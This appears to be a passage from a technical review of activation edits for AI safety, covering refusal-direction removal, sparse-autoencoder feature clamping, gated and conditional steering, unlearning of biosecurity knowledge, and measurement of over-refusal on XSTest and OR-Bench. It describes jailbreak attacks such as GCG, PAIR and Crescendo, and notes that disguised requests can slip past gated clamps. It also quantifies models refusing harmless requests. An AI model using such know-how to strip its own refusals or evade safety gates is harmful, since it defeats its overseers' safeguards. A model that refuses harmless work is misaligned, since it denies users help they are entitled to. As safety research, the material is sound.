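Erasure can also backfire as a safety measure, because a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text may produce more toxic text, as *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) points out. Developers usually want activations typical of toxic text to become typical of harmless text. The paper proves that, if the edit may alter only the toxic cases, the smallest change that does this is to add the harmless average minus the toxic average to each of them. If the averages were 26 for toxic text and 20 for harmless text, the edit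 would subtract 6 from the toxic cases and leave the rest alone. So when the aim is to change behaviour rather than hide a concept, this result supports a soft conditional edit, provided the developer can tell which cases are toxic.

Newer methods add constraints. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes one, SPLINCE, that erases a concept while preserving the activations' covariance with the labels of a chosen task. In principle, a developer could use it to protect a skill that overlaps with the erased direction.

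### Multiple-choice scores barely move

The best-studied case in chat models is removing the direction tied to refusal, which some developers do to reduce refusals of harmless requests. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, measured how this affected accuracy on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. As a control, they removed a random direction. The table gives each unedited model's percentage of correct answers, then the change in percentage points after each removal.

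| Model | Unedited score | Change, refusal direction removed | Change, random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Four of the six models scored slightly higher after removal. The largest change was a loss of 2.1 percentage points in Qwen3-32B, or 2.8% of its original score. Whether chance could explain this loss depends on how many answers switched between right and wrong. If 5% did, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points, and the loss would be hard to attribute to chance. If 20% did, the standard error would be 1.4 points, and a loss this large in one of six models would be unremarkable.

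The Gemma-3-12B result is a reason to interpret the table cautiously. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim looked for directions whose removal changed the model's predictions by less than a set amount, but found none in this model. They concluded that the direction they used also carried substantial information about harmless behaviour. Yet the model's MMLU score rose by 0.1 points. MMLU therefore seems insensitive to at least some of the damage that removal can do. It also measures only correct answers, so it would not detect a change in the model's expressed confidence.

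Random directions are also a weak control. The activation at any token usually has only a small projection onto a random direction, so removing that direction hardly changes the activation. Removing the refusal direction could therefore do more harm than removing a random one simply because it changes activations more, though a finding that it does no more harm is still reassuring. A direction with a similar average projection and variance would be a fairer comparison.

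A benchmark can also miss damage when the unedited model already scores close to chance, as *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) illustrates. The paper removed one or four directions associated with memorised text from Pythia-70M, a very small model, and no score on five short benchmarks changed by more than 2.9 points. But the unedited model scored only 26.6% on a test with four options and about 52% on two tests with two options each, so those scores had little room to fall.

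### Long reasoning suffers more

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) removed a refusal direction from four models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They tested these models, which have 7 to 20 billion parameters, on three harder benchmarks: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (varied reasoning puzzles). Scores fell in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, typically by 5–30% in relative terms. A 20% relative loss would take a model from 50% correct to 40%.

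Four differences between the studies might explain why one found almost no cost and the other a substantial one.

Differences in the models and the extent of the edit can't fully explain the different results. Qwen3-8B was in both studies. Its MMLU score rose slightly after removal, but reasoning scores fell in all but two of the twelve combinations, so at least one of its three must have fallen. Both studies also removed the direction at all layers and token positions. One edited the weights and the other could edit activations directly, but the two procedures are mathematically equivalent.

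Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim used the standard method, which takes the direction from activations just after the user's request. For their benchmark runs, Yamaguchi and colleagues instead averaged activations over all the tokens in the chain of reasoning. Directions from these two places generally had a low cosine similarity, so the studies probably removed quite different things, even from Qwen3-8B. A chain of reasoning that ends in refusal tends to discuss rules and consequences, while one that ends in an answer works through the problem. The difference between the average activations of the two could easily include part of what the model uses to solve problems, much as the direction against reward hacking also pointed towards finishing the task.

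Using the end of the prompt isn't reliably safer, though. Yamaguchi and colleagues recorded how often the chain of reasoning failed to finish within the token limit on requests that the models normally refuse. The last two columns give the change in this rate after removal, in percentage points.

| Model | Unfinished, unedited | Change, direction from reasoning | Change, direction from end of prompt |
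|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.3% | +2.3 | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.8% | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | +2.2 | −0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.4% | +1.7 | +37.5 |

Removing the direction taken from the end of the prompt did less damage than removing the one taken from the reasoning in three models, but much more in GPT-OSS-20B, which sometimes looped endlessly or wrote gibberish. Removing the direction taken from the reasoning raised the rate of such failures by only 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points. If the rates are similar on benchmark problems, unfinished answers explain only a small part of the larger losses.

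An edit may harm long answers more than short ones. The MMLU test allowed only four tokens, which leaves no room for written reasoning, whereas a competition problem can take thousands. Suppose an edit adds a 0.1% chance, at each step, of a mistake that makes the final answer wrong. A one-step answer then becomes 0.1% less likely to be right, a drop too small for a 1,000-question test to detect. Over 200 steps, the chance of avoiding such a mistake falls by 18%. Reasoning models often notice and correct their own mistakes, so the real effect should be smaller.

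Removing even a random direction changes long outputs. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one at all 80 layers of a model, in two runs of 50 completions each. The text changed in 42 completions in the first run and 44 in the second, although the behaviour under study persisted. Small disturbances therefore accumulate into different wording. It is unclear whether they also accumulate into wrong answers, and Yamaguchi and colleagues report no random-direction control on their benchmarks that would help to settle this.

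AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error of a single run is about 9 percentage points, or 18% of the score, so many of the individual losses could be chance. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions and a standard error of about 3.6 points at the same accuracy. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance. If removal had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least ten of twelve would fall only about 2% of the time.

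Noise therefore probably exaggerates some of the losses but doesn't fully explain them. The most likely remaining causes are where the direction came from and how long the answers were. Both differ between the two studies, so their effects can't be separated by comparing the results. Running both kinds of benchmark on Qwen3-8B with each direction would separate them. Both studies set the projection to zero, so adding a version that sets it to its ordinary mean would also show how much of the loss comes from choosing zero.

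## Holding a learned feature at a fixed value

Developers usually remove a direction to weaken a behaviour. Clamping an SAE feature can also strengthen a behaviour, by holding the feature well above its values on ordinary text. Both edits erase differences between tokens along the edited direction, but a high clamp also moves nearly every token's activations far along that direction.

O'Brien and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) give the fullest account of the drawbacks of holding a feature at a fixed value. They held a refusal feature at a high value in Phi-3 Mini. The model refused more dangerous requests, but it also refused more harmless ones and became much worse at general knowledge and arithmetic.

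### Where the clamp acts

Their SAE reads the residual stream after the sixth of the model's 32 layers. At each token, the clamp overwrites the refusal feature's value with a constant, such as 12, and adds the reconstruction error back before the next layer. If the feature's value was already 15, the clamp moves the activation 3 units backwards and weakens the signal it was meant to strengthen. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) gives this change of sign as a reason to study side effects with addition instead, which moves every token's activation in the same direction.

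O'Brien and colleagues also ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction without clamping anything. MMLU fell from 68.8% to 66.5%, while GSM8K rose from 82.5% to 85.7%. Imperfect reconstruction therefore can't explain the much larger losses they found with the clamp.

### Refusals and benchmark scores in Phi-3 Mini

To find a refusal feature, O'Brien and colleagues gave the model one prompt, a request for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then held each feature at 12 while the model answered 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, many framed as role-play or hypothetical scenarios. Feature 22373 increased refusals of unsafe prompts the most, so they used it in the main experiments.

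The table gives percentages. The system prompt told the model to be a responsible AI and to refuse users who kept trying to get around its safety instructions. Attention steering, a separate method, made 64 attention heads give more weight to that prompt. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Edit | Unsafe WildGuard refused | Safe WildGuard refused | Safe XSTest refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
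|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 55.2 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 83.5 |
| Attention steering | 91.6 | 56.4 | 71.5 | 56.3 | 63.8 | 69.1 |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 45.6 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 34.4 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 76.9 |
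| Both features at 12 | 98.8 | 90.3 | 69.6 | 26.0 | 53.2 | 8.3 |

Raising the feature's fixed value from 10 to 12 is a poor trade-off. It increases refusals of unsafe prompts by 5 points, but it also increases refusals of safe prompts by 28 points and lowers scores on MMLU by 23 points and GSM8K by 34.

Some of the over-refusal and lost capability comes from how O'Brien and colleagues chose the feature. They looked for the largest rise in refusals of unsafe prompts, which favours a feature that makes the model refuse everything. Without an edit, the model's refusal rate on WildGuard was 52 points higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones. Holding feature 22373 at 12 narrowed this gap to 28 points, while holding feature 20528 widened it to 60. A developer who selected for the widest gap would have chosen 20528 and lost only 6 points on GSM8K, though still 11 on MMLU.

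The system prompt left benchmark scores almost unchanged, but it raised refusals of unsafe prompts by only 11 points. It also made the model refuse 55% of XSTest's harmless prompts, more than either clamp of feature 22373 did.

Comparisons on longer attacks are less reliable. In a test called Crescendo, another language model tries to lead the target towards a harmful answer in up to ten turns. Averaged over five topics, the attack succeeded 56% of the time without an edit, 43% with the clamp at 10, 33% with the clamp at 12, and 29% with the system prompt. But it succeeded 71% of the time in the baseline for another experiment, which used the same system prompt. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a sign that it is difficult to rely on a language model as the judge.

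### Lost accuracy without refusals

O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals in all three benchmarks and found none, so the clamped model's lower scores came from wrong answers. In one GSM8K problem, a building has 15 floors of 8 units each, three-quarters of the units are occupied, and the task is to find how many are empty. The clamped model answered 270, although the building has only 120 units.

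Accuracy fell in every MMLU subject. The largest loss was in high-school world history, from 81% to 27%, and the smallest was in college mathematics, from 35% to 30%. The loss in mathematics was small mainly because the model started only 10 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Since the damage extends to subjects with no link to danger, a developer can't detect it by counting refusals.

Some of the MMLU loss may come from how the clamped model picks a letter. The correct answers fall about equally on A, B, C and D, but the clamped model chose C far more often than any other letter. Suppose it answered C to 75% of questions whatever they asked, and answered the rest as well as before. Its accuracy would be

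0.75 × 25% + 0.25 × 68.8% ≈ 36%,

which matches the measured score. In that case the model would still have most of its knowledge, and the clamp would mainly have damaged its ability to report it in this format. Reordering the options would test this, because a model that knows the answer should follow it to its new letter. But a preference for C can't explain all the damage, since GSM8K asks for a number and its score fell by more than half.

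### A philosophy feature as a control

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether safety features are unusually entangled with general ability by clamping feature 216, another of the 52, which makes the model discuss Western philosophy. In some cases, this lowered benchmark accuracy even more than clamping the refusal feature did. The model also brought philosophy into unrelated answers and made things up, such as that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

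The philosophy clamp also left the model refusing unsafe prompts only slightly more often than safe ones, although nobody had tried to change its safety behaviour. On the sample of 250 WildGuard prompts, refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 58% to 34%, and refusals of safe ones rose from 6% to 30%.

This is good evidence that the accuracy loss isn't specific to safety. It doesn't show that clamping any feature is equally harmful, because it adds only one feature, taken from the same refusal and the same layer. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports a much milder result in a medical model that takes both images and text. Its clamp measures a feature's value and subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation. Clamping a control feature this way left accuracy at 78.1%, compared with 78.2% without the edit. Removing a feature can therefore leave accuracy almost unchanged, at least when the task doesn't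 depend on that feature. Forcing a feature to be strongly active everywhere is a much larger change to the activations.

### How strength changes the cost

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with two other refusal features. The table gives percentages for the feature that preserved benchmark scores better. Clamp values aren't comparable across models because each SAE has its own scale.

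| Clamp value | Unsafe WildGuard refused | Safe WildGuard refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 78.9 |
| 1.5 | 72.8 | 6.9 | 65.6 | 81.4 |
| 2.5 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 59.1 | 60.7 |
| 3 | 82.2 | 16.2 | 53.1 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 84.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 0.4 |

The pattern is the same as in Phi-3 Mini, but low clamp values are useful in this model. With the clamp at 1.5, its refusal rate on unsafe prompts rose by 13 points and its MMLU score fell by only 2.4 points. Between 2.5 and 3, the GSM8K score collapsed while MMLU fell by only 6 points, so a developer who tested only multiple-choice questions could easily choose a setting that ruins longer answers. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts stayed at 8.0% with the clamp at 2.5. The main results table gives 60.65% for this figure, but that duplicates the GSM8K score and is probably a misprint.

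Whether a low clamp is strong enough depends on the attack. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradients to find a string of text that makes it comply. Holding both Phi-3 Mini features at 4 cut GCG's success rate from 54% to 13%, while MMLU fell by only 3 points and GSM8K rose by 2. However, the attacker had optimised the strings against the unclamped model, and optimising them against the clamped one might make the attack succeed more often. Another attack, PAIR, has a language model rewrite the request until it works. Holding feature 22373 at 4 lowered PAIR's success rate only from 91% to 87%. The rate fell to 10% only with a clamp at 12, the setting that ruined the benchmark scores.

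O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying the refusal feature's value instead of fixing it, which in principle leaves tokens unchanged where the feature is inactive. Multiplying by 100 left MMLU at 67.7% and GSM8K at 82.4%, but it didn't increase refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts, and it raised refusals of safe ones from 22% to 33%. Multiplying by 500 reduced MMLU to 1.8%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model must mostly have stopped giving valid answers. The refusal feature is evidently weakly active on ordinary exam questions too, and a large enough multiplier amplifies that activity enough to overwhelm the model.

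### A tolerable range in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) looked for a safe range of steering strengths in a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, using an SAE with millions of features. Its edit adds a constant multiple of the feature's direction to the activation, so it is soft steering, not a clamp. It is still relevant because a clamp moves the activation along the same kind of direction.

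The study tested 29 features related to social bias and political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29, accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, gave similar results. The shared range suggests that strength affects accuracy more than the feature's meaning does, though this can't be true of every feature. In Phi-3 Mini, the two refusal features differed by 22 points on MMLU and 41 on GSM8K when clamped to the same value.

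Steering had unexpected effects even inside the tolerable range. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the gender-bias score by 10%, but also raised the age-bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration itself changed them by only 3.9%. The texts that activate a feature are therefore a poor guide to what steering it will do. Benchmark accuracy barely moved in this range, so a stable score doesn't mean the model's other behaviour stayed the same.

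Some off-target effects were beneficial. Steering towards a feature for multiple perspectives reduced the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7% without lowering accuracy on the bias test. All these figures are noisy because Anthropic estimated them from ten sampled answers per question.

### Clamping features to suppress hazardous knowledge

Developers can also clamp a feature downwards to stop a model from using dangerous knowledge. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, using two small Gemma models and biosecurity questions from the WMDP benchmark. They set each selected biology feature to a fixed negative value whenever it was active and left it unchanged otherwise.

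The paper's detailed example is a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. One of the model's features responds to text about evolution and adaptation. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. The answer began to change only when the feature was held between −10 and −15. By −20 the model was more than 99% sure of a wrong answer. Its accuracy on unrelated questions hadn't dropped even at −30.

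An SAE feature is never negative in normal use, so the negative clamp deletes the feature and also pushes the activation to a place that the SAE never produces by itself. The clamp at zero failed, which suggests that the model could get the same information from elsewhere in the activation, and that the negative clamp worked by adding a misleading signal.

As a control, Farrell and colleagues kept the original features as the trigger but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen features. In gemma-2-2b-it, the random directions suppressed much less of the hazardous knowledge than the original ones and did more damage to ordinary text prediction. In gemma-2b-it, they worked about as well as the original ones, so the clamp may simply disrupt that model's processing whenever biology comes up.

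Suppressing several topics required more features, usually 10 to 20, and caused more side effects. Clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU, a fine-tuning method for the same purpose, did, but it harmed the prediction of web text less.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter trigger, holding five biology features in gemma-2-2b at −300 only when they exceeded a threshold. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 58.6% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and accuracy on 725 unrelated questions fell from 57.1% to 55.2%. A second version used ten biology features as the trigger for holding a refusal feature at −500, which lowered the two scores further, to 27.2% and 53.5%.

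These figures are probably optimistic, because they are the best results from a search over settings. It is also unclear whether the model lost any knowledge. Under an attack meant to extract the hazardous answers, the second version wrote gibberish, which suggests that it can't write coherently on the topic. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) also argues for making the clamp depend on context, and reports that this makes SAE-based unlearning effective where simpler clamping had been inadequate.

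### Newer models and larger autoencoders

Phi-3 Mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3 Sonnet and the Gemma models all date from 2024. Results from them show what can go wrong, but the losses may not be the same size in current models.

In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used O'Brien and colleagues' method to find refusal features in two Qwen3 models. They added the feature's direction at a middle layer instead of clamping the feature. In Qwen3-4B, refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 41% to 55%, but refusals of safe ones rose from 4% to 31%. The aim was to make the model refuse any request, so this isn't quite a failure, but it shows that a feature found from a single refusal can still be indiscriminate in a newer model. They ran no capability benchmarks, so the experiment can't show whether the loss of accuracy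 has also persisted.

O'Brien and colleagues suggested that larger SAEs might help, because their features tend to be more specific. Duan's experiments are indirectly relevant. In each of four models, Duan added 300 features one at a time and counted how many features in a later layer changed. Simple statistics computed beforehand, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles those of other features, predicted these side effects better than how often or how strongly the feature is active.

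Relative to their effect on the output, the 25 features that Duan predicted to be cleanest in Llama 3.1 8B disturbed about a quarter fewer later features than the 25 predicted to be messiest. With an SAE of about 128,000 features instead of about 32,000, the forecasts still worked, but using them to choose features helped less consistently. So each feature still needs to be tested, even with a larger SAE. The experiment compared how predictable the side effects were, so it doesn't show whether larger SAEs have fewer of them.

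### Clamps behind a gate

The most effective way to reduce the side effects so far has been to leave the feature unclamped on most inputs. O'Brien and colleagues clamped it at 12 only when a separate model classified the prompt as unsafe.

| Phi-3 Mini, feature 22373 at 12 | Unsafe WildGuard refused | Safe WildGuard refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
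| Always | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Only if the prompt seems unsafe | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

The gate kept about three-quarters of the gain in unsafe refusals and avoided nearly all of the damage. But the test favoured the gate, because WildGuard's developers built the classifier and probably trained it on similar prompts.

Ding, Xu and colleagues (*REINS*, August 2026) tested gating on a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base. They wrote 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as a question about money laundering presented as a request for advice on a film's crowdfunding campaign. Their method lets the model begin an answer, finds the features that contribute most to that beginning, and holds them at zero in a second attempt. It also increases the values of a fixed set of refusal features during the first few tokens of the new answer.

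Their gate needs no separate classifier. It averages the SAE features over the prompt and applies the edit only if the average points closely enough in the direction that separates harmful prompts from others. The table gives percentages. Collapsed answers are degenerate text, and the last column measures unintended changes to the model's output. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are harder knowledge and science tests.

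| Edit | Harmful answers | Clear refusals | Collapsed answers | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | Unintended changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| O'Brien-style refusal steering | 65.0 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 48.0 | 40.0 | 6.2 |
| REINS, always on | 26.3 | 63.7 | 2.7 | 45.4 | 35.1 | 26.4 |
| REINS with gate | 26.7 | 62.7 | 2.3 | 49.9 | 40.0 | 0.1 |

Ding and colleagues' adaptation of the older method reduced harmful answers by 25 points but didn't produce more refusals. Most of the reduction came from answers becoming degenerate text, which would count as a safety improvement on a test that measures only harmful answers. Refusals may have failed to increase partly because this is a base model. It hasn't had the training that teaches chat models to refuse, so there is little refusal behavior for a refusal feature to amplify.

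The always-on version of REINS still lowered each benchmark score by about 5 points and increased refusals of harmless requests. The gate avoided almost all of these side effects by leaving the edit off, so a harmless prompt that opens it by mistake still gets them in full. Gating also removes the guarantee that makes a clamp a hard limit. If an attacker disguises a request well enough to keep the gate closed, the model answers as if there were no clamp.

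## Effects on refusals of harmless requests

An edit that makes a model more cautious usually makes it refuse some harmless requests too. The size of this side effect is easy to misjudge because the measured refusal rate depends heavily on which prompts a test contains and how researchers score the answers.

### What counts as over-refusal

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines over-refusal as declining to give a helpful answer when a safe and plausible one exists. Whether a refusal is justified therefore depends on the request. "I can't help with that" is justified when someone asks for a bomb recipe, but it is an over-refusal when a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

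Many answers fall between refusing and helping. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, sort them into three groups:

- Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer, however inaccurate.
- Full refusal means that the model says it won't answer, or evades the question by offering only something else, such as ways to decorate a piñata instead of smashing it.
- Partial refusal mixes the two, as when a model warns that killing time is unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time at an airport.

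Failed answers are a separate problem from over-refusal. A clamped model that gets a sum wrong, for example, has still complied with the request.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

XSTest contains 250 safe questions, 25 of each of ten types, and 200 unsafe counterparts. One type uses homonyms, as in "How can I kill a Python process?", whose counterpart asks about killing a person. Other types cover violence in video games, definitions of alarming words, historical events and private details about fictional characters. Without the unsafe questions, a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score.

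Measured refusal rates depend on how the answers are scored. Röttger and colleagues had two people label each answer, then tried two automatic methods: searching for openings such as "I cannot", and asking GPT-4 to classify the answer. For Llama 2 with its original system prompt, the rate of full or partial refusals on the safe questions was 59.6% by human labels, 48.4% by the search and 36.0% by GPT-4. The search also misclassified "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" as a refusal. Rates from studies with different scoring methods are therefore not comparable, but the change an edit causes within one study usually is.

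OR-Bench is much larger because Cui and colleagues generated it automatically. They had a language model write about 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and rewrite each request as five harmless ones. They kept the 80,000 rewrites that a majority of three judge models considered safe and added 600 harmful prompts for comparison. OR-Bench-Hard is a subset of roughly 1,000 safe prompts that at least three leading models refused. Cui and colleagues scored responses to the full set by keyword matching and responses to the hard subset with GPT-4.

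Some of the "safe" prompts are probably harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that at most about 1.8% of the full set are. The share could be higher in the hard subset, since a harmful prompt is more likely to draw refusals from several models.

Models refuse harmless requests more often on both tests than in ordinary use. Every safe question in XSTest resembles an unsafe one, and Röttger and colleagues admit that some types of question are contrived. Cui and colleagues chose the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard because models had refused them. They note that this raises the refusal rates and that random samples of natural prompts produce very few refusals. If harmless borderline requests made up 1% of a service's messages and the model refused 40% of them, it would wrongly refuse 0.4% of all messages.

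Safety measures other than activation edits can also make models refuse more harmless requests. Among the 32 models Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Adding a system prompt that asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to be helpful and safe raised its refusal rate by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and about 55 on safe ones.

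### When unsafe requests are rare

Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages and 1% of them are unsafe. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, holding the refusal feature at 10 raised refusals by about 32 points on unsafe prompts and by 34.6 points on safe ones. If the same rates applied to the service, the clamp would cause

- 100 × 0.32 ≈ 32 more refusals of unsafe requests, and
- 9,900 × 0.346 ≈ 3,425 more refusals of safe requests.

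That is over 100 harmless requests refused for every additional unsafe one. In general, if u is the unsafe share of messages, the ratio is

(1 − u)/u × (rise in safe refusals)/(rise in unsafe refusals).

At u = 0.1%, it would be over 1,000.

These figures are only illustrative, because the rates come from WildGuard, a hard benchmark. The clamp would cause far fewer refusals of everyday messages, just as it caused none on exam questions and arithmetic problems.

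If 1% of messages are unsafe, the clamp would refuse as many extra safe requests as extra unsafe ones if the refusal rate for safe requests rose by only 0.33 percentage points. XSTest couldn't reliably detect such a small rise, because each of its 250 safe questions accounts for 0.4 points.

Refusing a harmless request needn't count as much as refusing an unsafe one. Röttger and colleagues think it reasonable to tolerate some over-refusal in return for much better safety. If the clamp makes the model refuse 100 more harmless requests for each additional unsafe request it refuses, the clamp is worthwhile if helping with an unsafe request does more than 100 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. This is plausible for help with a biological weapon but not for a rude joke.

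### Constitutional adapters

In *Constitutional Adapters* (September 2026), Lowet and Kurzeja tested edits that they had trained without any harmful requests. They had Claude Opus 5 write roughly 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should act and why. The documents were stories about well-behaved AIs and conversations in which an assistant gives advice on a difficult situation. A second set of similar size was based on a handbook on careful work that contained nothing about values.

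They trained a small add-on on each set and subtracted the second from the first, to cancel whatever the model had learned from the documents' style. A constitutional adapter is the result of this subtraction. One version is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which makes a small change to some of the model's weights. The other edits activations at every layer. Before the subtraction, each of its two parts has the form

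x = h + α max(0, w·h + b) v,

where training chooses w, b and v, and the developer chooses the strength α. The function max(0, …) is called a rectifier, or ReLU. It makes each part a soft conditional edit that leaves the activation unchanged whenever w·h + b is negative.

At the standard strength, the adapters raised refusals on XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard by 10–18 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, about as much as adding an ordinary refusal direction did. The next table shows the results for each test and for four measures of capability. All figures are changes in percentage points, averaged over three training runs. "Constitution only" marks results without the subtraction.

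| Edit | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | MMLU | GSM8K | Coding | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, constitution only | +20.1 | −0.7 | −4.1 | −4.2 | −10.5 | −28.6 |
| ReLU adapter | +20.8 | +6.3 | −2.9 | −4.6 | −7.7 | −13.1 |
| LoRA adapter | +19.3 | +8.1 | −4.2 | −2.2 | −20.8 | −14.3 |

The unedited model refused 5.0% of XSTest's safe prompts and 76.4% of OR-Bench-Hard's prompts, so refusal rates depend heavily on the test. Because the OR-Bench-Hard rate had little room to rise, the larger increase on XSTest is more informative.

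Lowet and Kurzeja describe the losses on MMLU and GSM8K as small or absent, but "small" is more accurate, since every run of both adapters scored below the unedited model on both tests. The losses were larger on coding and tool use. The ReLU version lost much less than the LoRA on coding, and the subtraction more than halved its loss on tool use. Some of the lost capability may be over-refusal, because when Lowet and Kurzeja trained LoRA adapters directly on the chat model instead of its base version, the edited model often refused the coding tasks.

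With the ReLU adapter, refusals on XSTest rose by 11 points in one training run and by 32 in another that differed only in the random order of the documents. The run with the most over-refusal also had the strongest defence against attacks spread over several turns, so a developer choosing the safest run also needs to check how often it refuses harmless requests.

The adapters reduced the success of multi-turn attacks by about 30 points on average, compared with about 8 for the refusal direction. However, they also reduced coding and tool-use performance more than the refusal direction, which lowered each by less than 2 points.

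The rectifier probably failed to prevent over-refusal because nothing in its training taught it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The training objective even penalized layers where the edit stayed off throughout a document.

### Steering only when a detector fires

A detector trained to recognise harmful requests should be more selective. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use the model's own activations for this. Their method, CAST, has two directions. The condition direction c separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the behaviour direction v produces refusals:

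x = h + g α v, where g is 1 if the detector fires and 0 otherwise.

The detector measures the cosine between h and its projection onto c, which in this plain form equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. A search over labelled prompts sets the layer, the threshold and whether the detector fires above or below that threshold. The model runs this check once, on the prompt. If the detector fires, the edit applies to every token of the answer.

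Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. The figures are percentages of prompts refused.

| Model | Harmful, no edit | Harmful, always on | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, no edit | Harmless, always on | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
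| Zephyr | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| Average of all seven | 43.8 | 93.0 | 84.0 | 1.8 | 85.4 | 3.6 |

In the example with 10,000 messages, steering that is always on would refuse 49 more unsafe requests and about 8,280 more safe ones, based on the average rates. CAST would refuse 40 more unsafe requests and 184 more safe ones. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, so they resemble ordinary messages more than WildGuard's prompts do but don't test how CAST handles borderline requests.

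The table also gives a rough idea of how often the detector errs. Qwen 1.5 1.8B refused 96.4% of harmless prompts when the edit was always on and 2.2% with CAST, so the detector must have flagged about 2.3% of them. By similar reasoning, it flagged about 83% of the harmful prompts, assuming its misses were unrelated to whether the model would have refused anyway. If 100 of 10,000 messages were harmful, the detector would flag about 83 of those and about 226 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of the messages it flagged would be harmless. As with the gated clamps, a harmless request that is wrongly flagged gets the full edit, and a harmful request that is missed gets none.

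Such errors can be concentrated in one kind of request. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied CAST to three other models in *AlphaSteer*, and all three then scored 0% on two mathematics benchmarks. The researchers think the detector misclassified the problems as malicious prompts. CAST raised refusals on XSTest by only 2.4 to 5.6 points, so that test alone would not have revealed the failure.

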